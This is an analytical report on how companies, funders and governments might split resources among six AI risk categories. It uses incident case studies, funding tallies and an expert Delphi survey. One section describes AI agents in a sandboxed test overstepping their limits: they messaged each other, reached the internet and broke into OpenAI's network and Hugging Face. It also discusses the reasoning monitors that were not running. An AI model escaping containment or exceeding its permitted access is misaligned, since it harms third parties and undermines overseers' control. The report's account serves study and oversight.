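# Dividing money and attention among AI risks: bias, misinformation, privacy, security, robustness and predictability

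## The six risk categories and the resources to be divided

Artificial intelligence systems cause several kinds of harm. Companies have a limited number of engineers to prevent them, regulators a limited number of inspectors, and charitable foundations a limited amount to give each year, so each must decide how much goes to which problem. An allocation, or split, is the share of a fixed budget, staff or attention that goes to each risk category. Three of the six categories are present harms that courts, companies and journalists already document: biased decisions, misinformation and fraud, and loss of privacy. Security, robustness and predictability are longer-horizon problems, whose worst consequences people expect from more capable or more widely used systems.

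Risk managers in every field must decide how to divide money and attention among risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which advises organisations to triage AI risks because resources are finite and risks differ in severity. The decision is harder for AI because the risk categories overlap. A budget-holder who does not define them first will pay for some problems twice and miss others.

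### Six categories, with a case for each

Bias means that a system treats people worse, or works less well for them, because of the group they belong to. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley, a job seeker, to pursue an age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over against Workday, which sells software that screens job applications. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies. Bias is often hard to establish because an applicant sees one refusal at a time, and only the pattern across thousands of refusals can show that something is wrong.

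Misinformation is false content that AI systems produce or spread. This category also includes fraud, the use of AI to deceive someone for gain. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that an impostor had imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio with AI-generated voice and text messages, and had contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. Fraud is grouped with misinformation because this scheme, like a fabricated news clip, depended on someone believing a falsehood, and because labels on synthetic media, detection tools and public warnings help against both. But fraud victims, unlike misled voters, can usually put a figure on their loss, so anyone who keeps a single budget line for the two should still record them separately.

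Loss of privacy is the exposure, sharing or inference of personal information without the person's consent. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside image-hosting sites. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*, the agents came across the images in OpenAI's research environment, where the company trains and tests models on anonymised consumer data.

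Security means keeping intruders out of AI systems and keeping AI systems from breaking into other people's computers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases.

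A system is robust if it keeps working on unusual inputs, in changed conditions or under deliberate attack. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless Waymo taxis stalled at junctions. Waymo later said that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. Each part of this process had worked on ordinary days, but according to Waymo, the power cut led to so many requests at once that the replies came late.

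Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do and when it will fail. It differs from robustness, since a taxi that stopped at every unlit signal would be predictable but not robust. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, provides a harmless example of unpredictability. The news item *OpenAI talks about not talking about goblins* reports that after a round of training, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins, especially when users chose a "Nerdy" personality. The habit carried over into later models until OpenAI added explicit instructions against it. Nobody had attacked the models and nothing had broken, but OpenAI had not foreseen this effect of its own training.

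### Where the six sit among 1,725 listed risks

Researchers keep catalogues that list far more than six AI risks. The largest is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery and colleagues' *The AI risk repository* (2026) counts 1,725 risks in it, drawn from 74 existing frameworks. Researchers built the repository because writers on AI use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes how the repository sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The table places the six categories within that scheme.

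| Category | Closest MIT subdomains | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1.1 unfair discrimination; 1.3 unequal performance across groups | Toxic content (1.2) shares the domain |
| Misinformation and fraud | 3.1 false information; 3.2 pollution of the information ecosystem; 4.1 disinformation; 4.2 fraud and scams | MIT files deliberate deception under malicious actors, apart from misinformation |
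| Privacy | 2.1 compromise of privacy | Surveillance is in 4.1, beside disinformation |
| Security | 2.2 system vulnerabilities and attacks; the cyber parts of 4.3 and 7.2 | 4.3 and 7.2 also cover weapons |
| Robustness | 7.3 lack of capability or robustness | Plain incapacity falls under the same heading |
| Predictability | Parts of 7.1 conflicting goals, 7.4 lack of transparency, 7.6 multi-agent risks | No subdomain bears the name |

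Of the six categories, predictability fits the MIT headings worst. A survey of departments' spending that used those headings would have no row for it, although the work exists under other names.

The number of entries in a risk category does not indicate the size of the problem. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), published in December, lists a little over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks. Adding nine more frameworks brought the total to 1,725. The count rises when researchers add documents, whether or not the world has become more dangerous, and a risk that many people write about will have many entries.

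Ten of the 24 subdomains lie wholly outside the six categories. They include all of MIT's socioeconomic and environmental domain: concentration of power, inequality and worse jobs, the devaluation of human work, racing between developers, failures of governance, and environmental harm. The other four are overreliance on AI, loss of human agency, toxic content and the welfare of AI systems. Most weapons development is also excluded, since only its cyber part counts as security. The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed placed two of the omitted risks, power concentration and racing, among the five most severe. But the remedies for unemployment or concentrated power lie largely in taxation, labour law and competition policy, which an organisation cannot readily trade off against funding a security team. A government that budgets for AI as a whole needs to cover more than these six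 categories.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" is only a rough division

People who argue about AI spending usually sort these categories by when the harms appear. Saeri and colleagues contrast familiar risks, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud, with emerging ones, such as AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Research has split along a similar line. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed 3,555 papers and found that AI ethics has long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while AI safety mostly tries to anticipate what more capable systems might do. It also found that the two fields overlap heavily, for example on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

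The line between present and future problems is useful as a first sketch, but it is misleading as a rule for setting budgets. Robustness and predictability count as future problems, yet the San Francisco taxis stalled in 2025. Privacy counts as a present problem, but its harm can outlast the system that caused it. A person can change a leaked password in a minute, while a leaked medical record or a picture of someone's face stays accurate for decades. OpenAI got most of the 53 images taken down, but PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that some still seemed to be online days after the disclosure. The company also said it could not warn the people affected, because its technical approach and privacy policy prevented it from matching the images to their owners again.

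Each harm has its own time horizon, and harms in the same category can have very different ones. A funder who labels robustness "long-term" and postpones work on it also postpones work on the robustness failures happening this year.

### One event, three categories: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents trying to pass the test found ways to message one another, got onto the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. METR, an outside organisation that investigated,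 estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The investigators cautioned that the logs were incomplete and that they had used other AI agents to help read them.

The incident is a security event if the question is how an intruder got in and what was taken. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described it on 16 July as an intrusion that reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) filed its first notice under "Security". Security spending would pay for tighter isolation of test computers, fewer routes to the internet, and faster detection.

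The incident can also be classed as a robustness failure if the question is whether the models kept to their task when conditions turned unusual. OpenAI's figures support that reading. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that met an apparently impossible task seldom gave up. OpenAI had also run the test with fewer safeguards than its public products carry. When it later repeated such tests with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. On this reading, the money goes to training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

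A third reader might see a predictability problem, since one of the outside investigators titled her essay on the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In late May, though, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It has since calculated that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. On this reading, the money should go to monitoring and to rules about who must act on an alert.

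In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and later concluded that misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what the model's developers intended, had driven it.

Public records count this affair differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from the news and labels them. Between 20 July and 23 August, it produced at least seven entries for this one affair. All seven are labelled "robustness & digital security", which combines two of the six categories. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) adds privacy, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) adds safety, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks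 Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) adds accountability. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) makes the opposite mistake by combining events at four different developers into one entry. The AI Incident Database, where human editors sort the incidents, lists the whole affair as a single item, *Incident 1604*, with twelve reports attached.

A budget-holder who adds up harm by label would therefore count the break-in several times. A budget-holder who asks each team to report its own incidents might not count it at all, since security staff can call it a training problem, researchers can call it a security problem, and a product team can point out that the model was never on sale. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know what the other team had seen in May. The sensible rule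 is to record the harm once, under the category that describes what the victim suffered (here, security), and to record the remedies wherever the money is spent. Slattery and colleagues follow a similar rule in the MIT repository, coding each risk to its single most relevant domain while accepting that the domains overlap.

### What there is to divide, and who divides it

Money is the easiest resource to count, but it is often not the scarcest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list attention, public awareness and preparedness alongside funding as the things over which the two research fields compete. For a developer, the list also includes skilled staff and computing power. After the break-in, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, devoted much more computing power to monitoring, and temporarily paused one kind of training on models it intended to release. These measures cost money and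 delayed its own research. These resources can't be freely exchanged for one another. Money can buy computing power fairly quickly, but hiring experienced security engineers takes longer, and money can hardly buy a legislature's time.

Five groups make the decisions. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, control the most computing power and are the only ones who can change a model before release. Firms that use AI, such as banks or hospitals, can test a system on their own customers' cases and restrict what it may do, but can rarely retrain it. Governments have public money, legal power and much of the political attention. Philanthropic funders can pay for work that has no customer. Researchers divide their own working time, often in response to what the other groups will fund.

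These risks mostly harm people other than those who make the decisions. The experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues gave developers and public authorities the most responsibility for the risks, and judged users and the general public the most exposed to them. Economists use the term "externality" for harm that an organisation's decision causes to others. For example, Hugging Face bore part of the cost of a test from which it had nothing to gain.

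Each of these groups needs to consider the marginal return on spending as well as the size of a risk. The marginal return is the harm that the next million dollars would prevent, given what is already in place. It tends to shrink as spending grows, a pattern called diminishing returns. The first smoke alarm in a house may save a family, the second helps if it is on another floor, and the tenth adds almost nothing. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising effort in proportion to expected harm. Following that rule would mean continuing to spend on the largest risk even when the same money would prevent more harm in a neglected category. A formula for dividing a budget has to compare marginal returns across categories, and nobody can estimate those without knowing how much each category already receives.

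## Measuring what is spent now

A baseline is a record of what each risk category already receives. Returns diminish as a category receives more, so a funder without a baseline can easily choose the weaker grant. Suppose two teams each ask for $1 million, one to audit hiring software for bias and the other to search AI models for security flaws. If nobody has audited the ten most widely used hiring products and four other teams are already searching the same models, the bias team has the better claim, because the security grant would only add a fifth search. If the facts were reversed, the security team would have the better claim.

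Anyone building a baseline should note four things about each amount before adding it to a total:

- the period it covers, since some announcements give one year's money and others five;
- its stage, which may be a promise, a signed commitment or a payment;
- its place in the chain of donors, because a grant that passes through two foundations appears in the accounts of both;
- the risk category of the work it pays for.

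Published figures usually give the period they cover. They often mix money promised with money paid, and their headings almost never match any of the six categories.

### Philanthropy

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, covers thirteen funders of AI safety, a field concerned mostly with longer-term problems. Manifund, a grants platform, includes itself in the list. The table shows the bulletin's figures in millions of US dollars, and the last two rows are sums.

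| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its stated allocation to catastrophic risks, a wider heading than AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An "up to" figure for all its causes |
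| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | A job advertisement from August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Its main grant round |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 | Mixed |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates Western AI safety philanthropy at $250 million to $600 million a year. The 2025 total falls within that range, but the 2026 total is three times its upper end. Giving is clearly growing, but the 2026 total is much less reliable. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological threats and AI's effect on young people, but it had not published a list by November. The estimate for the foundation and the figure from Longview's abandoned web page together make up $450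 million, almost a quarter of the 2026 total.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and supplied 72% of the listed giving in 2025. When a funder this large changes its plans, the marginal return on everyone else's grants changes too, so smaller funders should ask about its plans before they choose a category.

Its public grants database is a poor guide to those intentions. For 2026 it lists 88 grants from the two relevant funds, worth about $287 million. Manifund found three large commitments missing from it: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These total at least $240 million, so the database omits nearly half of the commitments visible across the two sources.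 Totals for past years also change. One fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million in the two weeks before 1 October 2026, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants. A baseline should therefore record the date each figure was read.

When grant recipients do several kinds of work, spending on one kind can be estimated with a lower and an upper bound. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $34.3 million in grants in 2025. The AI total was $28.2 million counting only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI, and $30.6 million counting the whole grant of every organisation that does some AI work. The midpoint is $29.4 million, compared with about $2.6 million for biosecurity and smaller sums for causes such as forecasting and fertility. The same method would work for the six categories,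 although the bounds would be much further apart.

Funders' own labels can't replace this sorting. In 2026 the fund ran a "Fairness Track", which received $8 million, and a "Freedom Track", which received $31 million, though the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. An analyst would need to read the grants before counting the $8 million as spending on bias.

A foundation that pays for research on biased hiring software or leaked medical records would not normally appear in a list of AI safety funders. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, announced in October 2025 that it would give $500 million over five years. Its themes are democracy, education, culture, work and security, which cut across the six categories. The pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of the $566 million above. This does not show that present harms receive less than a fifth as much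 money, because the first figure is a promise averaged over five years, the second is an estimate of one year's grants, and they come from lists with different scopes.

### Governments

The largest public figures on spending mostly cover purchases of AI. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers 1,743 US federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention artificial intelligence. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, whose potential value was $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that potential value.

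None of this spending can be counted in a baseline for risk reduction, because the contracts' industry codes describe only the kind of business involved. Two broad codes, for professional services and for information, cover 98% of the spending, so a firm that builds a military model and a firm that tests it for robustness could share a code. The search for "artificial intelligence" also misses any contract whose description doesn't include those words.

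The budgets of national institutes that test AI models are a closer measure of spending on these risks. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The United States provided $10 million in 2024 for the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute (C$10 million a year), and Australia announced A$29.9 million over four years (about A$7.5 million a year). These are announced budgets, and each pays for work on several risks.

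Public research grants sometimes name a risk category. AI Forge, a joint programme of the US defence agency DARPA and the US National Science Foundation, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for one year. According to Manifund, it covers robustness, interpretability (the study of how a model computes its answers), control and assurance. But many programmes pool public and private money. The UK institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, and nobody has published each backer's share. Someone tallying government, company and charitable spending separately could therefore count the whole sum three times.

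### China

Independent funders make almost no AI safety grants in China. ChinaTalk attributes this mainly to the rules on charity, since the country has plenty of rich people and interested graduates. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and companies gave 77% of the Chinese total. The 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept supervision, and places their work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Donors keep to approved causes. In 2023, 37% of donations went to health and 25% to education.

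Foreign money cannot easily fill the gap. Another 2016 law requires overseas nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits once got 80–90% of their funding from abroad, but within a few years of the law got 80–90% of it from within China.

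Safety work in China goes on inside state-backed institutions. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme but also develops its own models, so its safety spending is hidden in a larger budget. China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people already employed by universities and state bodies. A baseline should record China's spending as "missing", not zero. A zero would suggest that the first dollar there has an unusually high return, when a foreign funder may have no lawful way to spend it.

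### Frontier developers

In March, Olson (2026) argued in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The developers had declined to give her staff numbers, so she used her own count. The full column, which Mint ran in India as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about one in thirty.

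Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, produced the number by collecting LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Including these people raises the count, but the method can miss employees who have no public profile or whose profile does not mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low. Anthropic objected in particular to its figure of 119, saying that safety work is part of what all its key teams do. None of the companies offered a better number, so outsiders cannot check the objection. The count also predates the Hugging Face break-in, after which OpenAI moved staff to security.

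If we assume that each of the 373 people costs $500,000 to $1 million a year in pay and overheads, their employers spend $187 million to $373 million a year on them. Even without computing power, that is a third to two-thirds of the philanthropic total for 2025. Leaving developers out of a baseline because their data are poor would be a larger error than including a rough estimate with a wide range.

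Headcounts from different years rarely cover the same group of people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, and that only about 16 remained. Glass.ai counted a much broader group, including people who guard against harm to users' mental health, so plotting the two counts together would show a large increase in safety staff that may not have happened.

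Kokotajlo's account dates from the aftermath of the best-known promise in this area. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. By the following May both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. When he resigned, Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A baseline that counted the promise as four years of spending would have been wrong within ten months. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount was fixed in mid-2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the company's computing power with every new data centre.

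Computing power remains the largest gap in these figures. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving customers took $2.38 billion, and the outlet estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split, so nobody outside the company can tell whether safety research gets closer to 1% or 10% of the $5.93 billion. At 1%, it would get $59 million in six months, nearly as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for the whole year. At 10%, it would get $593 million, more than all the philanthropic giving listed for 2025.

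Two other public records offer weaker evidence. Epoch AI, a research group, found that over a year sales and related roles grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Openings show a funder where the next hires will go, which headcounts don't. But a company that doubles its openings can advertise more safety jobs than before even as their share falls.

Publications are the other record. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* gathers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and uses a language model to estimate from each title whether the work concerns safety. This method can track a company's published interests over time, but not its spending, because a post that two people wrote in a week counts as much as one that took a large team a year, and companies choose what to publish.

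### Firms that use AI

Banks, hospitals and other firms that use AI spread their spending on AI risks across legal, compliance and computer-security budgets, where little of it is labelled as AI spending. Surveys usually ask managers which AI risks their firm is working to reduce. A bank with forty privacy engineers and a clinic that pays a lawyer for one afternoon can both tick "privacy". If the share of firms ticking the box rises, more firms are doing something, but total spending could have risen or fallen.

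A survey meant for setting budgets would collect staff hours and outside fees for each risk category, along with what the firm would have spent anyway. Few managers could answer from memory. Until such figures exist, survey percentages can show which risks firms recognise, but they should be reported separately from spending.

### Whether grants and research are out of step

Some people who track the field argue that grant funding doesn't match research output, citing interpretability as their main example. Grants explicitly for interpretability total only about $1 million, yet researchers posted several hundred papers on it in 2025 alone. Governance, by contrast, has more grant money than its number of papers would suggest.

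The claim accurately describes labelled grants, but it doesn't show where money is short, because most interpretability funding comes from other sources. Developers pay their own researchers to do the work, and one start-up, Goodfire, raised $50 million from investors for it, about fifty times the labelled grants. Some of the work is also funded by general-support grants to research organisations, which are not labelled as interpretability funding. Governance researchers often produce briefings and draft rules that never enter a database of papers.

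The totals also depend on how large grants are categorized. Grant records from before 2024 show almost no money for evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Counting Canada's entire C$50 million institute under evaluations would make the topic look well funded, while counting it as general support for the field would leave the topic looking as poorly funded as before. A funder should not move money toward interpretability because of this ratio, and would do better to ask a few research groups which projects they have dropped for lack of money.

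### Errors that make totals unreliable

Double counting is the best known of these errors. In 2025 Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers. BlueDot has since made 1,276 grants of its own, worth $9.15 million by November 2026, so some of the same dollars may appear in both organisations' totals. Similarly, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund moved $1.75 million through its Manifund account in 2025, when the platform recorded about $6 million in total.

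Manifund warns of this double counting but expects it to make little difference to the overall total. BlueDot and Manifund together make up about 1% of the giving expected in 2026, which supports that view. Double counting could still badly distort the figure for a small category, where a few million dollars may be most of the funding. The way to avoid this is to count each dollar once, where it reaches the people who do the work, and to subtract the money that intermediaries pass on from the totals of the foundations that gave it to them.

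Counting promises as spending causes larger errors. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived, and the announcement is no longer on its website. Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This should be listed separately from cash, because a research group cannot pay salaries with computing time. The OpenAI Foundation counts approved agreements towards its goal of $1 billion in a year, but by late September it had paid out nearly $200 million across all programmes.

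Ordinary product work is harder to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and is now a standard step in making a commercial chatbot. An engineer who uses it to reduce false statements is improving the product and reducing misinformation at the same time. A workable test is whether the company would do the work if only outsiders bore the harm. If it would, the work counts as risk reduction. Work that the company would do only to please customers also prevents harm, so it still belongs in the baseline, but it should be listed separately because it will probably continue without a grant.

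That distinction also suggests that companies spend more undisclosed money on robustness and security than on bias or fraud. Customers notice when a model breaks down or an intruder steals their data, so companies have commercial reasons to pay for robustness and security. They have less reason to pay for preventing bias or fraud, because a rejected job applicant is not a customer of the firm that sells the screening software, and someone cheated with a cloned voice is not a customer of the firm that sells the cloning software. A funder who looks only at grants will therefore probably overestimate how neglected robustness and security are.

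A company can measure its own current spending far better than anyone can measure the whole field's. It can ask each team leader to divide staff hours and computing use among the six categories, with an extra line for work that serves several. Where a figure is missing, it should enter a range and check whether its decision would differ between the low and high ends. Most entries for the whole field would be such ranges.

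| Category | Nearest published figure | Status of that figure | Total for the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Humanity AI's $500 million over five years, across broader themes | Promise known; share for bias missing | Missing |
| Misinformation and fraud | None in the funding records above | Missing | Missing |
| Privacy | None in the funding records above | Missing | Missing |
| Security | Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field | Combined sum known; share for security missing | Missing |
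| Robustness | AI Forge awards of about $1.5 million each, shared with three other topics | Size of award known; number of awards missing | Missing |
| Predictability | A joint call of up to $10 million for research on how AI agents behave in groups, from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others | Ceiling known; awards missing | Missing |
| AI safety as a whole, mostly the last three categories | $566 million from the philanthropic funders that Manifund lists for 2025 | Estimated | Missing, since company spending is undisclosed |

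## Estimating the harm in each category

Spending records show where money goes, but not how much harm is left to prevent. Analysts usually measure that harm by its expected value, which is the chance that something happens within a set period multiplied by the damage if it does. For example, a 10% chance of losing $5 million this year has an expected cost of $500,000. Analysts estimate the chance and the damage from records of past harm, expert judgement, or models that break a harm into steps. Records work best for fraud, experts give rough estimates for every category, and models so far mainly cover cyberattacks. Comparing the six categories therefore means comparing estimates of very different quality.

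### Incident counts

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on published reports. Counting their entries would not measure harm, even without duplicates like those for the Hugging Face break-in, because a chatbot's rude answer and a fraud that empties a thousand bank accounts can each be one entry.

A harm reaches these collections only if someone notices it, connects it to an AI system and gets it published. That can happen within minutes when driverless taxis get stuck at a junction, but biased decisions often go unnoticed. One member of the expert panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled gave the example of the statistical formula hospitals use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants more often and are more likely to die waiting. Each death looks like the result of kidney disease,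 so nobody files an incident report.

Suppose 40% of AI-enabled frauds lead to a published report, but only 1% of biased decisions do. A database with 400 fraud entries and 50 bias entries would then represent 1,000 frauds and 5,000 biased decisions. Nobody knows the real reporting rates. A budget set in proportion to incident counts would favour harms with an identifiable victim and a clear moment of failure.

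Unprecedented harms do not appear in incident records, and their absence is weak evidence that they are unlikely. By a common statistical rule, if something has not happened in n years, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n a year (at 95% confidence). Three years without an incident involving a new kind of system would rule out only rates above about one a year, and only if the system is not becoming more capable. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, judge AI incident reports too scarce for robust quantitative analysis and add that reports about existing models may not describe how new ones behave. Incident records are more useful as a source of cases and as a lower bound.

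### Reported fraud losses

Official fraud records measure the harm in dollars. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded nearly $21 billion in reported losses for 2025. About 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for about $893 million, or roughly 4% of the total losses. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, recorded $12.5 billion in reported fraud losses for 2024, without a separate figure for AI. The two agencies' totals can't be meaningfully added because they cover different years and the same complaint can reach both agencies.

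The $893 million figure may understate the harm that AI causes, because many victims never complain, and people cheated by a cloned voice may not know it was synthetic. It may also overstate the harm, because criminals would have obtained some of the money without AI.

The right estimate of harm depends on the decision. Suppose criminals steal $900 million in a year through AI-assisted scams and would have stolen $600 million without AI. A bank paying for fraud prevention should use the $900 million, because its customers gain from every dollar it saves. A developer deciding whether to release a voice-cloning tool should use the $300 million that AI adds.

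Estimating the harm from bias requires the same choice of comparison. The panellist who described the kidney formula asked whether to measure its harm in absolute terms or against the most likely alternative. That alternative might be an expensive blood test, which the same patients might not get because their insurance doesn't cover it.

### How the Delphi study worked

Expert judgement can cover harms that leave no records. In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions several times, and between rounds its members see one another's anonymous answers and reasons. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts from 37 countries, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

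The survey covered the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository, and experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely each level was over the next five years, and they did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

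The severity scale describes each level in ten areas of harm. The table shows four of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
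| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Over 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

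Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the columns are hard to compare. Systemic discrimination is on the same level as a financial loss of at most $1 million, although a biased hiring product could cost rejected applicants far more than that in wages. The AI-linked losses that victims reported to the FBI for one year already fall within "severe". The wording of the scale could therefore make bias score below fraud, even if the experts thought the two equally serious.

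No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test with six experts because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

### What the experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues give exact figures for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm in five years, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
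|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems.

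A funder should budget from the whole distribution of points rather than the average severity, because the steps between severity levels differ greatly in size. For discrimination, one panellist put 70 points on "substantial" (level 3) and 30 on "severe" (level 4), which gives an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. That is close to the panel's average for false information, even though this panellist put no points on catastrophe. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm and one that is equally likely to be negligible or catastrophic both average exactly 3, but the first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion.

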